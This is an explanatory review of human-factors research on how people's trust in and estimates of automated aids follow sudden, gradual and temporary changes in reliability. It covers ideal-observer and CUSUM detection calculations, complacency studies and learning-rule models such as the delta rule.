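# Gradual and sudden changes in automation reliability and how trust follows them

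## What does it mean for trust to keep up with changing reliability?

Automated aids are machines and programs that advise people, warn them or take over part of a task, such as a collision alarm in a cockpit, a program that marks suspect patches on an X-ray, or a controller that runs a pump. Most of them make mistakes, and how often they do can change while people are using them. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with technical systems, have asked since the early 1990s how well users keep up with such changes. They have worked mostly in the laboratory, with simulated aids.

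Suppose a radiologist uses a program that sorts chest X-rays into normal and suspect, and its accuracy falls from 90% to 70%. In a *sudden change*, the whole drop happens between one image and the next. In a *gradual change*, or drift, accuracy might fall by a tenth of a percentage point with each image, taking 200 images to reach 70%. In a *temporary dip*, accuracy stays at 70% for a while, say thirty images, and then returns to 90%. In their widely cited review *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See distinguish acute failures, after which the automation regains its former capability, from chronic ones, which last. This distinction depends only on whether the loss ends, so a chronic failure can be sudden or gradual.

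*Reliability* is the probability that the program's output is correct on a given occasion. Two hundred images after the trouble began, the program that failed overnight and the program that drifted are both 70% reliable, but their users have had different experiences because the first has made about 60 errors and the second about 40. An unchanged program would have made about 20.

The radiologist's *judged reliability* is her own estimate of how often the program is right. *Miscalibration* is the gap between judged and true reliability. If she would still say 88% on the morning after the overnight fall, her miscalibration is 18 points. The *detection lag* is the number of images between the change and her noticing it. This count has a clear starting point when the change is sudden, but not when reliability drifts. One could start counting at the first image, when reliability has fallen by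 only a tenth of a point, or at the hundredth, when it is down to 80%, and the two choices give very different lags for the same person. If a dip lasts thirty images and she needs forty to notice it, she may lower her estimate just after the program has recovered, so she first overestimates its reliability and then underestimates it.

*Trust* is an attitude rather than an estimate. Lee and See define it as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals in a situation where the person is uncertain and vulnerable. Researchers usually measure it with a rating. Lee and See draw good calibration as a diagonal line on which trust matches the automation's capability, with overtrust above the line and distrust below it. This diagram helps illustrate the problem, but its two axes have no common unit. A mark at 70 on a slider from no trust to complete trust does not mean that the person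 expects 70% of the outputs to be correct. Researchers can therefore tell whether trust ratings moved in the same direction as reliability, and how soon, but not how many points too high the ratings are. Lee and See describe this timing as *temporal specificity*, which is high when trust reflects moment-to-moment changes in capability and low when it reflects only long-term ones.

The radiologist shows *dependence* on the program when she accepts its verdict or changes her own to match. Dependence does not always change with trust. According to Lee and See, the decision to use automation is also affected by workload, the effort of switching it on, the perceived risk and users' confidence in their own skill. For example, an operator may trust a system but have no time to engage it. Someone's trust can therefore keep up with changing reliability while their dependence lags, or the reverse.

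Reliability mostly changes for ordinary reasons. Bad weather can degrade an aid for an afternoon, causing a dip. A sensor that wears or collects dirt causes drift. A program trained on one hospital's images can do worse when the patients or scanners change, quickly or slowly depending on how the new cases arrive. A software update can raise or lower reliability from one day to the next, as happens with AI systems already in use. Often the screen does not show the loss, which is called *silent degradation*. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship sailed off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

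### What the user can observe

The radiologist cannot observe the program's reliability directly, only whether it sorted each image correctly. The good program missorts one image in ten on average and the degraded one three in ten, so any single error could come from either. This makes "keeping up" less simple than it sounds. If she revised her estimate of the program's reliability sharply after every error, she would follow a real decline quickly but also see declines that had not happened. Waiting for a long record would make her less likely to be misled by chance, but she would take longer to notice a real change.

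Sometimes the user does not see even the single outcome. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) describe a hypothetical clinical decision system that tells two patients, Mark and Brian, that their risk of colon cancer is very low and that they need no colonoscopy. The system is wrong about both. Mark insists on a colonoscopy anyway, and it finds polyps that a surgeon can remove. Brian does not have one and learns of the error only when he is diagnosed with cancer. Yang and colleagues use the case to ask whether the two men would lose the same amount of trust. The case also shows that users' actions can affect when they see evidence of an error, since Mark found the error early because he had not followed the advice.

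Lee and See point out that a person can watch a system that highlights possible targets without relying on it, because the raw image is still there to compare. A person can observe other automation, such as a pump controller, only while using it. If the operator takes over the pump by hand and the controller's reliability then improves, the operator can find out only by switching it back on. Lee and See suggest this as one reason why trust fails to recover fully after an improvement.

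How to interpret a lag in trust depends on what feedback the experiment gives participants. If they learn after every trial whether the aid was right, they have the best evidence a user could have, so any remaining lag comes from how they use that evidence. If they never learn the correct answer, they can judge the aid only by their own impression of the task, and a slow response may only reflect poor evidence.

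### The usual experiment

In most studies, people complete many short trials with an aid whose error rate the experimenter has programmed. In the study by Yang and colleagues, for example, 75 participants looked at 150 pictures and later completed 40 trials, each of which required them to pick the picture they had seen from a pair. On each trial, a participant chose a picture, received the aid's suggestion of left or right, made a final choice and was told whether it was correct. Because there were only two pictures, participants could also tell from this feedback whether the aid had been right. They then rated their trust on a slider, which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 100. The aid's reliability stayed fixed at 70%, 80% or 90%, depending on the group, and Yang and colleagues studied how the trust ratings changed from each trial to the next.

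To study changing reliability, an experimenter keeps this arrangement and alters the error rate partway through, usually without telling the participants. The results then depend on the order of successes and failures, and by chance one person could see a run of early errors while another sees none. Dekarske, Kong and Joshi (2024), in *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy*, dealt with this by giving everyone in a group the same trials in the same order. Their 80 participants searched a hidden grid for odd-looking circles alongside simulated searchers that reported 20%, 50% or 100% of what they had found. After each of 63 trials, the participants marked on a nine-point scale how far they agreed that the searcher was reliable and, separately, that they trusted it. Asking the two questions separately is good practice, but agreement that a searcher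 "is reliable" is not an estimate of a probability. The experimenter has to ask how likely the next output is to be correct to get that estimate.

Researchers can collect trust ratings after every trial, after a block of trials or only at the end. A block average is easy to collect but hides changes within the block. Over 50 trials, an aid that is 90% reliable for the first 25 and 70% reliable for the rest averages 80%, as does an aid that drifts evenly from 90% to 70% or one that stays at 80% throughout. Likewise, a person whose trust falls from 80 to 40 halfway through the block has the same average as a person whose trust stays at 60. Researchers also can't use block averages to measure a detection lag shorter than the block.

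Averaging over people causes a related problem, even when participants rate their trust after every trial. If ten participants each lower their trust in a single step, but on ten different trials, the group average falls gradually even though no individual's trust did. A smooth curve in a published figure may therefore reflect either gradual adjustment by individuals or abrupt changes that happened at different times.

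A single questionnaire at the end of a run is even worse for measuring whether trust keeps up with reliability. Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, argue that it masks what happened during the run and gives too much weight to the first and last events, which people remember best. Yang and colleagues give the example of two people who report the same level of trust at the same moment, although one person's trust is rising and the other's is falling.

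Asking people to rate an aid every minute gives them a reason to watch it that ordinary users lack. An alternative is to let participants choose when to rate. In *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task* (2024), people directed a robot arm that sorted stowage aboard a simulated space station. The arm's performance changed from trial to trial, and participants could move a trust slider whenever they liked. The slider records when each rating changes, but a period without movement is harder to interpret, because the person may be satisfied with the old rating or may have forgotten about it. None of these ratings directly records whether someone has *noticed* a change in reliability, since trust may also dip after an unlucky error when reliability has not changed. *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes* (2024) examines detection specifically,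 using a simulated robot in virtual reality.

### From a faulty pump to a changing error rate

John Lee and Neville Moray turned the question of how trust changes over time into an experiment in a study published in 1992. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which they could control automatically or by hand. According to Yang and colleagues, the participants completed 60 trials over three days, the first ten for training, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each trial. Trust rose mildly while the plant worked and fell sharply when a pump failed to respond accurately on trials 26 and 40.

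Accounts of those faults differ. Yang and colleagues mention two faults on two trials, while Dekarske and colleagues write that the pump failed for one trial on one day and for every trial on another. The second account fits better with Lee's (1992) dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, which reports that the effects of both "transient and continuous faults" spread over several trials. So trial 26 was probably a one-trial dip in reliability, and trial 40 was probably the start of a lasting loss.

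Lee and Moray described the ratings with a time-series equation, which Dekarske and colleagues print in this form:

$$\text{Trust}(t) = \phi_1\,\text{Trust}(t-1) + A_1\,\text{Performance}(t) + A_1\phi_2\,\text{Performance}(t-1) + A_2\,\text{Fault}(t) + A_2\phi_3\,\text{Fault}(t-1) + a(t)$$

Trust on trial *t* depends on trust on the previous trial, and on how well the plant performed and whether a fault occurred on each of the two trials. A₁ and A₂ weight the effects of performance and faults, φ₂ and φ₃ adjust how much the previous trial's performance and fault count, and *a(t)* is random variation. The important number is φ₁, the share of the previous trial's trust that carries over.

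In an example with invented values, φ₁ is 0.6, φ₃ is zero, performance is steady, and a fault immediately lowers trust by 2 points. After a one-trial fault, trust is 2 points below its old level, then 1.2, then 0.72, then 0.43, and it keeps recovering towards that level. If the fault persists, each trial adds a new 2-point loss to what remains of the earlier ones, so trust is down 2 points, then 3.2, then 3.9, and it settles 5 points below its old level. In both cases trust takes several trials to adjust. The closer φ₁ is to 1, the longer this takes, and the delay is the same whether trust is falling or recovering.

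Later modellers have relaxed that last restriction. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) still computes trust from earlier trust and the system's performance, but switches between sets of coefficients, so trust can respond differently to good and bad performance. Other researchers use formal models of learning, in which each outcome corrects a running estimate.

According to Lee and See's summary of the evidence, a chronic fault lowers trust only until operators understand it and learn to work around it. Trust then stops falling even though the machine has not improved. It would be odd to call this a failure to keep up, since an operator who knows exactly how a pump goes wrong can reach their goals with it. The wording of the question also matters. Lee and Moray told participants that they would assess the plant's performance by its predictability, its dependability,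 their faith in it and their trust in it, and Dekarske and colleagues suspect that this made the trust ratings reflect the plant's performance more.

An operator can see a pump fault directly and has no hidden reliability rate to work out. Later experimenters varied the rate itself. The survey *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right* (2017) describes an early study in which people classified characters while handling a distracting second task, and could use or ignore an aid of varying reliability. Pilots used the aid more than students did, but both groups reacted alike when its reliability changed. In the driving study *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (2021), participants' trust dropped steeply when automation that had worked well became unreliable for a while, and it recovered only gradually over the intersections that followed. When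 an experimenter sets the rate, researchers can compare participants' estimates with the true rate trial by trial.

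## How many observations does it take to notice that reliability has dropped?

Even a perfectly attentive radiologist needs time to notice that a program's reliability has fallen from 90% to 70%, because a good program makes errors too. An ideal observer who sees whether every output is correct provides a benchmark for how much time. This observer knows that reliability is either still 90% or has fallen to 70%, and knows on which image the fall would have happened.

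Each outcome then changes the odds of a fall by a fixed factor. An error has a 30% chance if reliability has fallen and a 10% chance if it has not, so one error triples the odds. A correct output has a 70% chance in one case and a 90% chance in the other, so it multiplies the odds by 0.78. It takes between four and five correct outputs to cancel one error. The product of all these factors is the *likelihood ratio*, the number of times more probable the whole record is if reliability has fallen than if it has not. Statisticians usually take its logarithm, because logarithms add up where factors multiply. If r₀ is the old reliability and r₁ the new one, the log-likelihood ratio after *n* outcomes x₁ to xₙ is

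$$\Lambda_n = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \frac{P(x_i \mid r_1)}{P(x_i \mid r_0)}$$

Once reliability has fallen, this sum grows on average by the following amount per trial:

$$D = r_1 \ln\frac{r_1}{r_0} + (1-r_1)\ln\frac{1-r_1}{1-r_0}$$

For a fall from 90% to 70%, *D* is 0.154. A likelihood ratio of 100 to 1 corresponds to a sum of ln 100, or 4.61, so the observer needs about 4.61/0.154 = 30 images to reach it. The number of images is very different for other falls.

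| Fall in reliability | One error multiplies the odds by | One correct output multiplies them by | Average evidence per trial (*D*) | Trials to reach 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 50% | 5 | 0.56 | 0.511 | 9 |
| 90% to 70% | 3 | 0.78 | 0.154 | 30 |
| 90% to 80% | 2 | 0.89 | 0.044 | 104 |
| 90% to 85% | 1.5 | 0.94 | 0.012 | 376 |
| 75% to 65% | 1.4 | 0.87 | 0.025 | 186 |

When a drop in reliability is half as large, an observer takes three to four times as long to detect it. A ten-point drop also takes almost twice as long to detect from a starting level of 75% as from 90%, because errors are already common at 75% and a few more stand out less.

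Whether a ratio of 100 to 1 is enough proof depends on how likely a fall in reliability was to begin with. If the radiologist has good reason to think that only one program in a hundred degrades like this, that ratio brings her only to about even odds.

The trial counts are also averages, and individual runs vary a great deal. Thirty images from a 70% reliable program contain nine errors on average, and nine errors give the ratio of 100 to 1. But about one in six runs of thirty images contains six errors or fewer, and with six errors the ratio is less than 2 to 1. Two equally careful radiologists using the same degraded program could therefore reach very different conclusions after thirty images.

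### When nobody knows the moment of the fall

Users do not normally know when reliability might have fallen, and adding up the evidence from the first day does not solve this. While the program is still 90% reliable, each image lowers the sum by 0.116 on average, so after 100 images the sum is near −11.6. If reliability then fell to 70%, it would take about 76 more images just to return the sum to zero.

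The standard remedy is the cumulative-sum detector, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954 for inspecting factory output. It adds up the same evidence but never lets the total drop below zero:

$$S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + \ln \frac{P(x_t \mid r_1)}{P(x_t \mid r_0)}\right)$$

The detector raises an alarm when S reaches a chosen threshold. S cannot fall below zero, so a program's past reliability does not increase the number of later errors needed to trigger the alarm.

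For a fall from 90% to 70%, a simple version that can be kept on paper adds 4 points for every error and subtracts 1 for every correct output, which is close to the true ratio of 4.4 to 1. The table gives this version's average performance at four thresholds. The lags assume that the score is at zero when reliability falls, which is the least favourable starting point.

| Alarm threshold (points) | Average trials between false alarms at 90% | Average lag after a fall to 70% |
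|---|---|---|
| 8 | 81 | 11 |
| 12 | 348 | 19 |
| 16 | 1,250 | 27 |
| 20 | 4,280 | 34 |

At the lowest threshold, two errors in a row are enough to trigger an alarm. A radiologist using this rule would notice a drop in reliability after about 11 images, but she would also raise a false alarm about once every 81 images when the program's reliability had not dropped. Each 4-point increase in the threshold adds about eight images to the lag and makes false alarms three to four times rarer. A short detection lag is therefore hard to judge without knowing how often the same person reports changes that have not happened.

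A detector tuned to a large drop in reliability is slow to detect a small one. With the threshold at 12, the paper version takes an average of 99 images to react to a drop from 90% to 85%, and it gives a false alarm about every 348 images. A gradual decline is even harder to detect at first, because reliability in the early trials is so close to the old level.

### When the user never learns the right answer

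Users who get no feedback can still compare the aid's output with their own judgement.

Take a task with two possible answers, such as normal or suspect. The user alone would be right with probability *q*, the aid is right with probability *r*, and each makes errors independently of the other. With only two answers to choose from, they agree when both are right and also when both are wrong:

$$P(\text{agree}) = qr + (1-q)(1-r) = (1-q) + (2q-1)\,r$$

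A change in reliability therefore changes the rate of agreement by only (2*q* − 1) times as much. If the user is right 60% of the time (*q* = 0.6), a drop in the aid's reliability from 90% to 70% lowers agreement only from 58% to 54%. This 4-point change is also harder to detect because chance variation is greatest near 50%. An ideal observer who saw only agreement and disagreement would need about 1,400 trials to reach 100-to-1 evidence, compared with 30 with feedback. If the user is right 90% of the time, agreement falls from 82% to 66%, and the observer would need 63 trials. A user who can only guess (*q* = 0.5) learns nothing about the aid's reliability from agreement.

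The people who most need an aid are the least able to tell that it has got worse. But the formula treats every case alike, and users usually know which cases they are sure of. Someone who recognises the right answer with certainty in a fifth of cases and guesses in the rest is also right 60% of the time overall. If they judge the aid only on the cases they are sure of, and it is equally reliable on the others, they reach 100-to-1 evidence after about 150 trials instead of 1,400.

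The assumption of independent errors fails in the other direction if hard images mislead both the program and the radiologist. The two will then agree on wrong verdicts, and she will take the agreement as confirmation. If the program's new errors are mainly on images she also misreads, agreement could even rise while reliability falls.

### People who decide after six observations

Furuya, Battistel and colleagues (2024), in *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Simulated Robot Reliability Changes*, gave human participants almost all the information the ideal observer has. Twenty students wearing virtual-reality headsets watched a robot arm sort objects into two bins, one object every four seconds, and could see where each object went. They pressed a button when they felt they understood how reliable the robot was. Its reliability, which was 25%, 50% or 75%, then either stayed the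 same or switched immediately to another of these levels. Participants pressed a trigger when they noticed a change and again when they felt confident about the new level, then reported whether reliability had risen, fallen or stayed the same. Each person saw all nine combinations of starting and final level three times, mixed with ten trials at random levels that kept them from learning the three values.

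Participants noticed a change after a median of four or five sorted objects and felt confident after five to seven, depending on the combination. They were correct in 36% of the cases without a change, in 48% of those with a 25-point change and in 67% of those with a 50-point change. Guessing among the three possible answers would give 33%, so participants did hardly better than chance when the robot had stayed the same. In almost two-thirds of those cases, they reported a change.

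The median time to the first press was 15.4 seconds when reliability fell, 16.4 seconds when it rose and 16.3 seconds when it did not change. The data did not support Furuya and colleagues' predictions that people would notice declines sooner than improvements (p = 0.097 for the effect of direction) and larger changes sooner than smaller ones. If people take about as long to "detect" a change when there is none, the time mostly measures how long they are willing to watch before responding. With 20 participants, the study does not rule out that people notice declines slightly sooner.

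Five to seven observations can be enough to notice a large drop in reliability but not a small one. When reliability fell from 75% to 25%, the median participant felt confident after five objects, which would typically give an ideal observer evidence of about 16 to 1 that reliability had fallen. When it fell from 75% to 50%, the median was seven objects, and the evidence was still below 3 to 1. To reach 100 to 1, an ideal observer would need about 8 objects for the large drop and 32 for the small one. Participants judged 70% of the large drops and 54% of the small ones correctly. They were less accurate when the evidence was weaker, but they observed only slightly more objects when the drop was small.

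Furuya and colleagues argue that people also made poor use of what they saw. They compare participants with an observer who counts successes. When reliability rises from 50% to 75%, for instance, at least four of the next six objects will be in the right bin 83% of the time, yet participants recognised this rise in only 50% of cases. The comparison is a little unfair, because an observer who calls four or more successes out of six an increase, and two or fewer a decrease, will say "no change" only after exactly three. That happens in 31% of the cases where reliability has stayed at 50%. In two of the three conditions without a change, participants did better than this observer would have.

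A fairer test averages over rises, falls and no change from the same starting level. From 50%, the counting rule with six objects is right in 66% of cases, while participants were right in 40%. Some of this gap must come from the rule's assumptions, such as exact knowledge of the starting level. Participants had only their own impression of that level, and they chose how long to spend forming it.

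People who watched for longer were right more often, and differences in watching time accounted for about 44% of the differences in accuracy between participants. The others may have answered early because doing so shortened an hour of watching a robot sort objects, and the paper mentions paying the students for taking part but not for accuracy. Changes were also common, occurring in six of the nine combinations, and someone who has noticed this needs less evidence before reporting another. A person at work whose aid rarely changes in reliability has reason to wait longer.

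### Small losses from a high or a middling start

Participants waited far longer before reporting a drop in an experiment on losses of 5 and 10 percentage points. In *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) reanalysed data from a study that three of them had published as *Can humans timely and accurately perceive silent failures in automated decision aids?* Sixty people inspected smartphone screens for scratches with the help of an aid. In each of 12 scenarios, they first had 60 training trials, or 100 if they needed them, with an aid that was 75% or 90% reliable. They then completed 100 more trials in which its reliability was 0, 5 or 10 percentage points lower. The aid's errors were false alarms in half of the scenarios and missed scratches in the other half. Participants checked each output and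 pressed a "Failure" button when they first judged that the aid had become permanently worse.

Tan and colleagues estimated how large a drop in reliability had to be for half of the participants to have reported it by a given trial. They did this by fitting a curve for each starting level that relates the size of the drop to the probability of a report. After 20 trials, the threshold was 18.2 percentage points for aids that started at 75% reliability and 15.7 points for aids that started at 90%. After 100 trials, the thresholds were 2.5 and 4.6 points, respectively.

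The early thresholds are uncertain because no participant experienced a loss of more than ten points. At 20 trials, the fitted probability of having reported a ten-point loss was about 14% for both starting levels, and the thresholds of 16 and 18 points were extrapolated well beyond the data. Their confidence intervals are therefore wide, at about 13 to 20 points for the 90% start and 14 to 25 for the 75% start. The two starting levels differed reliably only at 80 and 100 trials.

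By then, people who had started with the more reliable aid needed a larger drop in reliability before they reported one. Tan and colleagues infer that a good early record makes people conservative, so they dismiss the first extra errors as chance. This is plausible, but a simpler explanation also fits the same numbers.

The threshold counts every report, including those from people whose aid had not changed. According to the fitted curves, a participant with average readiness to press the button had a 31% chance of pressing it within 100 trials if their aid stayed at 75% reliability, and a 9% chance if it stayed at 90%. If a third of people press the button without any loss of reliability, a small loss is enough to bring the total to half, so the threshold looks impressively low, and random pressing would lower it further.

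The curve for the 90% start is steeper than the curve for the 75% start, and by 100 trials the two cross at a loss of about eight points. At ten points, people with the better aid were slightly more likely to have reported the loss. Conservatism alone would not produce this crossing, because it would make reports rarer at every size of loss. But we would expect it from the evidence available, since a ten-point loss from 90% provides 1.8 times as much evidence per trial as a ten-point loss from 75%.

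Applying the same simple rule to both groups can show whether a change of attitude is necessary. Suppose everyone reports a failure if 100 trials contain at least six more errors than the starting reliability would produce on average, or at least 31 errors for the 75% aid and 16 for the 90% aid. The table compares the results of this rule with the values from the fitted curves of Tan and colleagues.

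| Loss | Fitted reports, 75% start | Fitted reports, 90% start | Six-error rule, 75% start | Six-error rule, 90% start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 9% | 10% | 4% |
| 5 points | 68% | 55% | 45% | 43% |
| 10 points | 91% | 94% | 83% | 87% |

The rule gives fewer reports than the participants did, as expected, because they could press the button at any point and had many chances to be misled by a run of errors. But in every row the two aids are in the same order as in the participants' results. The 90% aid gets fewer reports than the 75% aid when there is no loss, and more when there is a ten-point loss. The calculation produces this pattern without assuming more caution with the better aid, because error counts vary more by chance when errors are common, by about 4.3 errors per 100 trials at 75% reliability and 3 at 90%.

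The training phase adds to this, because a participant who has seen 60 trials of a 75% reliable aid and remembers them perfectly still has an estimate with a standard error of 5.6 points, against 3.9 points for a 90% aid. People could press "Failure" because the aid happened to perform better in training than its true reliability. A good record may still make people more conservative about reporting failures, but to establish this, an experiment would have to compare people with equal evidence or separate their readiness to report from their ability to tell whether reliability has dropped. The original experiment found that people with the more reliable aid reported failures later but more accurately, which fits both explanations.

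Differences between individuals were larger than the effect of the aid's starting reliability. When the aid's reliability stayed at 75%, a participant whose readiness to press the button was one standard deviation above average had a 75% chance of pressing it within 100 trials, while a participant one standard deviation below average had a 6% chance.

Tan and colleagues do not say whether the aid lost its reliability in one step, so this experiment may not concern a sudden change. They measure the loss from the training level and count trials from the end of training, which would fit a loss that was complete when the 100 trials began. If reliability instead declined during those trials, participants had less evidence than the calculation above assumes.

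After 20 trials with an unchanged aid, the average participant in the scratch experiment had less than a 2% chance of having reported a failure. By contrast, the students who watched the robot reported false changes in 64% of cases, after about a third as many observations. The students had to give an answer before each trial could end, whereas the scratch inspectors could keep working without pressing the button. The number of observations people seem to need therefore depends heavily on what the experimenter asks them to do.

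### Aids that nobody is watching

In both experiments, participants knew that reliability might change, and their task was to watch for changes. People who use automation at work are seldom in that situation. *Is Something Wrong?*, a review of research on how people notice malfunctions, uses as its main example a pilot who has learned to rely on the autopilot but must still detect when it fails. A person in this position may stop looking for failures.

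Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, provided the first experimental evidence of this. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they had to detect the ones it missed. For some people, the routine detected a constant proportion of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the proportion alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at detecting the malfunctions it missed than people with the changing one.

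The researchers called this *complacency*. They compared constant with changing reliability, not high with low. A user whose aid has behaved the same way for a long time will be checking it least when it finally changes. However, when monitoring was the participants' only task, they detected failures very efficiently, whether or not reliability was constant.

A later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), also concludes that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not cure it. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which presents a questionnaire on people's tendency towards complacency, summarises studies in which people detected more failures when an aid was less reliable, but still fewer than when they worked by hand. People who trusted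 an aid more also monitored it less effectively.

It is less clear what happens in the mind of someone who has stopped checking. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* tested whether a reliable aid lets attention drift to unrelated thoughts, and found that mind wandering did not depend on how reliable the automation was. The sample of 16 volunteers from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA is too small to settle the question, but the result leaves room for a more ordinary explanation, that busy people look at whatever seems most likely to need their attention.

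If the radiologist verifies a random tenth of the program's outputs, she collects a tenth of the evidence, so she needs about 300 images instead of 30 to establish that its reliability has fallen from 90% to 70%. The experiments on robots and scratches largely avoided this delay by making people watch, so the detection times they measured probably underestimate how long users with other work to do would take.

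### Errors that leave no trace

Even a user who looks at every output will notice some errors more easily than others. When the program marks a healthy patch of lung as suspect, the radiologist can look at that patch and see that nothing is there. She is less likely to notice a tumour the program has missed, because no mark on the screen prompts her to look again.

Suppose the program is 90% reliable, with false alarms on 5% of images and misses on another 5%, and she notices every false alarm but only one miss in five. She therefore sees errors on 6% of images. Reliability then falls by 20 points, to 70%. If all the new errors are false alarms, she sees errors on 26% of images, and an ideal observer who noticed only the errors she does would need about 23 images to reach 100-to-1 evidence of the drop. If they are all misses, she sees errors on only 10% of images, and the same observer would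 need about 386.

Experiments that report a single detection time for "errors" can hide this difference. The scratch experiment varied whether the aid's errors were false alarms or misses, but the thresholds of Tan and colleagues average over the two. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026), published in *Human Factors*, addresses the problem more directly by examining how users' estimates of a decision aid's reliability depend on their experience with it and on how conspicuous its errors are. It considers both whether the estimates are sensitive to differences in reliability and whether they are well calibrated. For example, a user who overlooks most misses may correctly notice that one aid is less reliable than another but still overestimate the reliability of both.

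Users cannot count failures that they have no sign of. In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) documented 22 incidents over eight weeks in a personal assistant built on large language models, which ran about 40 scheduled jobs and sent the results to people. The system had 4,286 automated tests of its code. During these incidents, there were at least 28 times when a failure produced no error signal that reached a person in a form they could act on. This is one author's record of one system, so it cannot show how common such failures are elsewhere. But while such a failure lasts, more outputs don't give the user more evidence that reliability has dropped.

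## How do people revise their estimate after each outcome?

Many users keep a rough estimate of how good an aid is and adjust it as they go, without ever definitely deciding that the aid has changed. A button press can only record when someone makes that decision, so an experimenter has to ask for the estimate after every outcome to follow the adjustments.

Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues did this in three experiments with students at the University of Western Australia. They reported the first in *The perception of automation reliability and acceptance of automated advice* (2022) and the other two in *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability* (2022).

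### An aid that classifies ships

Participants saw a sea chart on which small white circles stood for vessels. They used a set of rules to classify each vessel as one of six types, such as cargo vessel, and stated how confident they were. An automated aid then recommended a type, which they could accept or reject. A final screen showed the correct type, their own answer and the aid's. On the same screen, they estimated the aid's reliability directly by answering the question "what is the probability that the automation's next classification will be correct?" with a slider that ran from 0 to 100 and always started at 50.

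The eight groups saw the following levels of reliability.

| Experiment and group | Vessels 1–40 | Vessels 41–80 | Vessels 81–120 | Vessels 121–160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, high | 90% | 75% | 75% | – |
| 1, low | 60% | 75% | 75% | – |
| 2, start-high | 95% | 55% | 95% | 55% |
| 2, start-low | 55% | 95% | 55% | 95% |
| 2, constant | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 3, small drop | 90% | 70% | 90% | 90% |
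| 3, medium drop | 90% | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| 3, large drop | 90% | 30% | 90% | 90% |

Every change was sudden and came without warning. In Experiment 3, the experimenters told participants at the start that the aid had been 90% reliable in the past. In the other two experiments, participants had to work out its reliability themselves.

The experimenters also fixed the number of errors in each block of eight or ten vessels. At 90% reliability in Experiment 3, every block of ten contained exactly one error. This removed much of the chance variation that can mislead a user.

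In the first experiment, participants began by underestimating the aid's reliability. After its reliability moved to 75%, both groups' estimates moved towards 75% but did not reach it, even after 80 vessels at that level. This pattern alone does not show how they were learning, because someone who remembered every outcome since the start and reported the overall percentage would also fall short of 75%, finishing at 80% in the high group and 70% in the low group.

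Participants gave lower estimates immediately after the aid made an error. This is an example of a *recency effect*, the extra weight that people give to recent evidence. A person who only kept a running total would show almost no such effect after 100 vessels, because one more outcome can change the overall percentage by at most one point.

In the other two experiments, Hutchinson and colleagues again found that early estimates differed from the aid's true reliability. They also found that people who had seen the aid perform badly gave lower estimates even after it became highly reliable again.

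Participants accepted the advice more often when they judged the aid to be more reliable than themselves. This makes sense, because an aid that is right 60% of the time is worth following if you would be right only half the time alone. But in the group that started with the 60% aid, Hutchinson and colleagues found that acceptance rates tracked the aid's true reliability more closely than they tracked participants' estimates of it. In the later experiments, low reliability made estimated reliability and acceptance rates diverge.

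Some of this may have happened without participants judging the aid. A participant who has already chosen "cargo vessel" will presumably accept the same recommendation from the aid, and a more accurate aid matches a competent user's choices more often. If the acceptance rates included these matches, they would rise and fall with the aid's true reliability whatever participants thought of it.

### Counting, correcting and switching

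In *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, Strickland and colleagues (2024) tested eight rules that participants might have used to arrive at their estimates, using data from all three experiments. They fitted each rule to each person separately, which avoids the problems of averaging over people. Earlier modellers had mostly tested one rule at a time, sometimes on trust averaged over a group.

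The first rule is *counting*. The user assumes that the aid has one fixed reliability and treats every outcome as equally informative about it. If N₁ is the number of correct outcomes so far and N₀ the number of incorrect ones, the estimate is

$$r_t = \frac{p + N_1}{p + q + N_1 + N_0}$$

The numbers *p* and *q* describe the user's belief before the first outcome. They work like imaginary outcomes, so someone with *p* = 9 and *q* = 1 starts with an estimate of 90% and holds that estimate as firmly as if it came from ten observations. Formally, the belief is a beta distribution, a probability distribution over all possible values of reliability, and the formula gives its mean.

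Each new outcome moves this estimate less than the one before, which is right only if the aid's reliability never changes. In the start-high group of Experiment 2, the aid's true reliability was 95%, 55%, 95% and 55% over the four phases. A person who started with no prior belief and weighted every outcome equally would finish those phases with estimates of 95%, 75%, 82% and 75%.

The *delta rule* keeps the size of the correction constant. Let *x* be 1 if the aid was correct and 0 if it was not. The user compares *x* with the old estimate and moves the estimate by a fixed fraction of the difference:

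$$r_t = r_{t-1} + \alpha\,(x_t - r_{t-1})$$

The difference in brackets is the *prediction error*, and the fraction α is the *learning rate*. With a learning rate of 0.1, a mistake by the automation lowers an estimate of 90% to 81%, while a correct answer raises it to 91%. The fall is nine times as large as the rise, even though the learning rate is the same, because the mistake was less expected. Some other models also weight successes and failures separately.

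A share 1 − α of the old estimate carries over each time, so the delta rule is a close relative of Lee and Moray's equation for trust, with 1 − α in the role of φ₁. Written out in full, the estimate is a weighted average of everything the user has seen, in which the outcome *i* steps back has weight

$$\alpha(1-\alpha)^i$$

With a rate of 0.1, the latest outcome has a weight of 10% and the one ten steps earlier has 3.5%.

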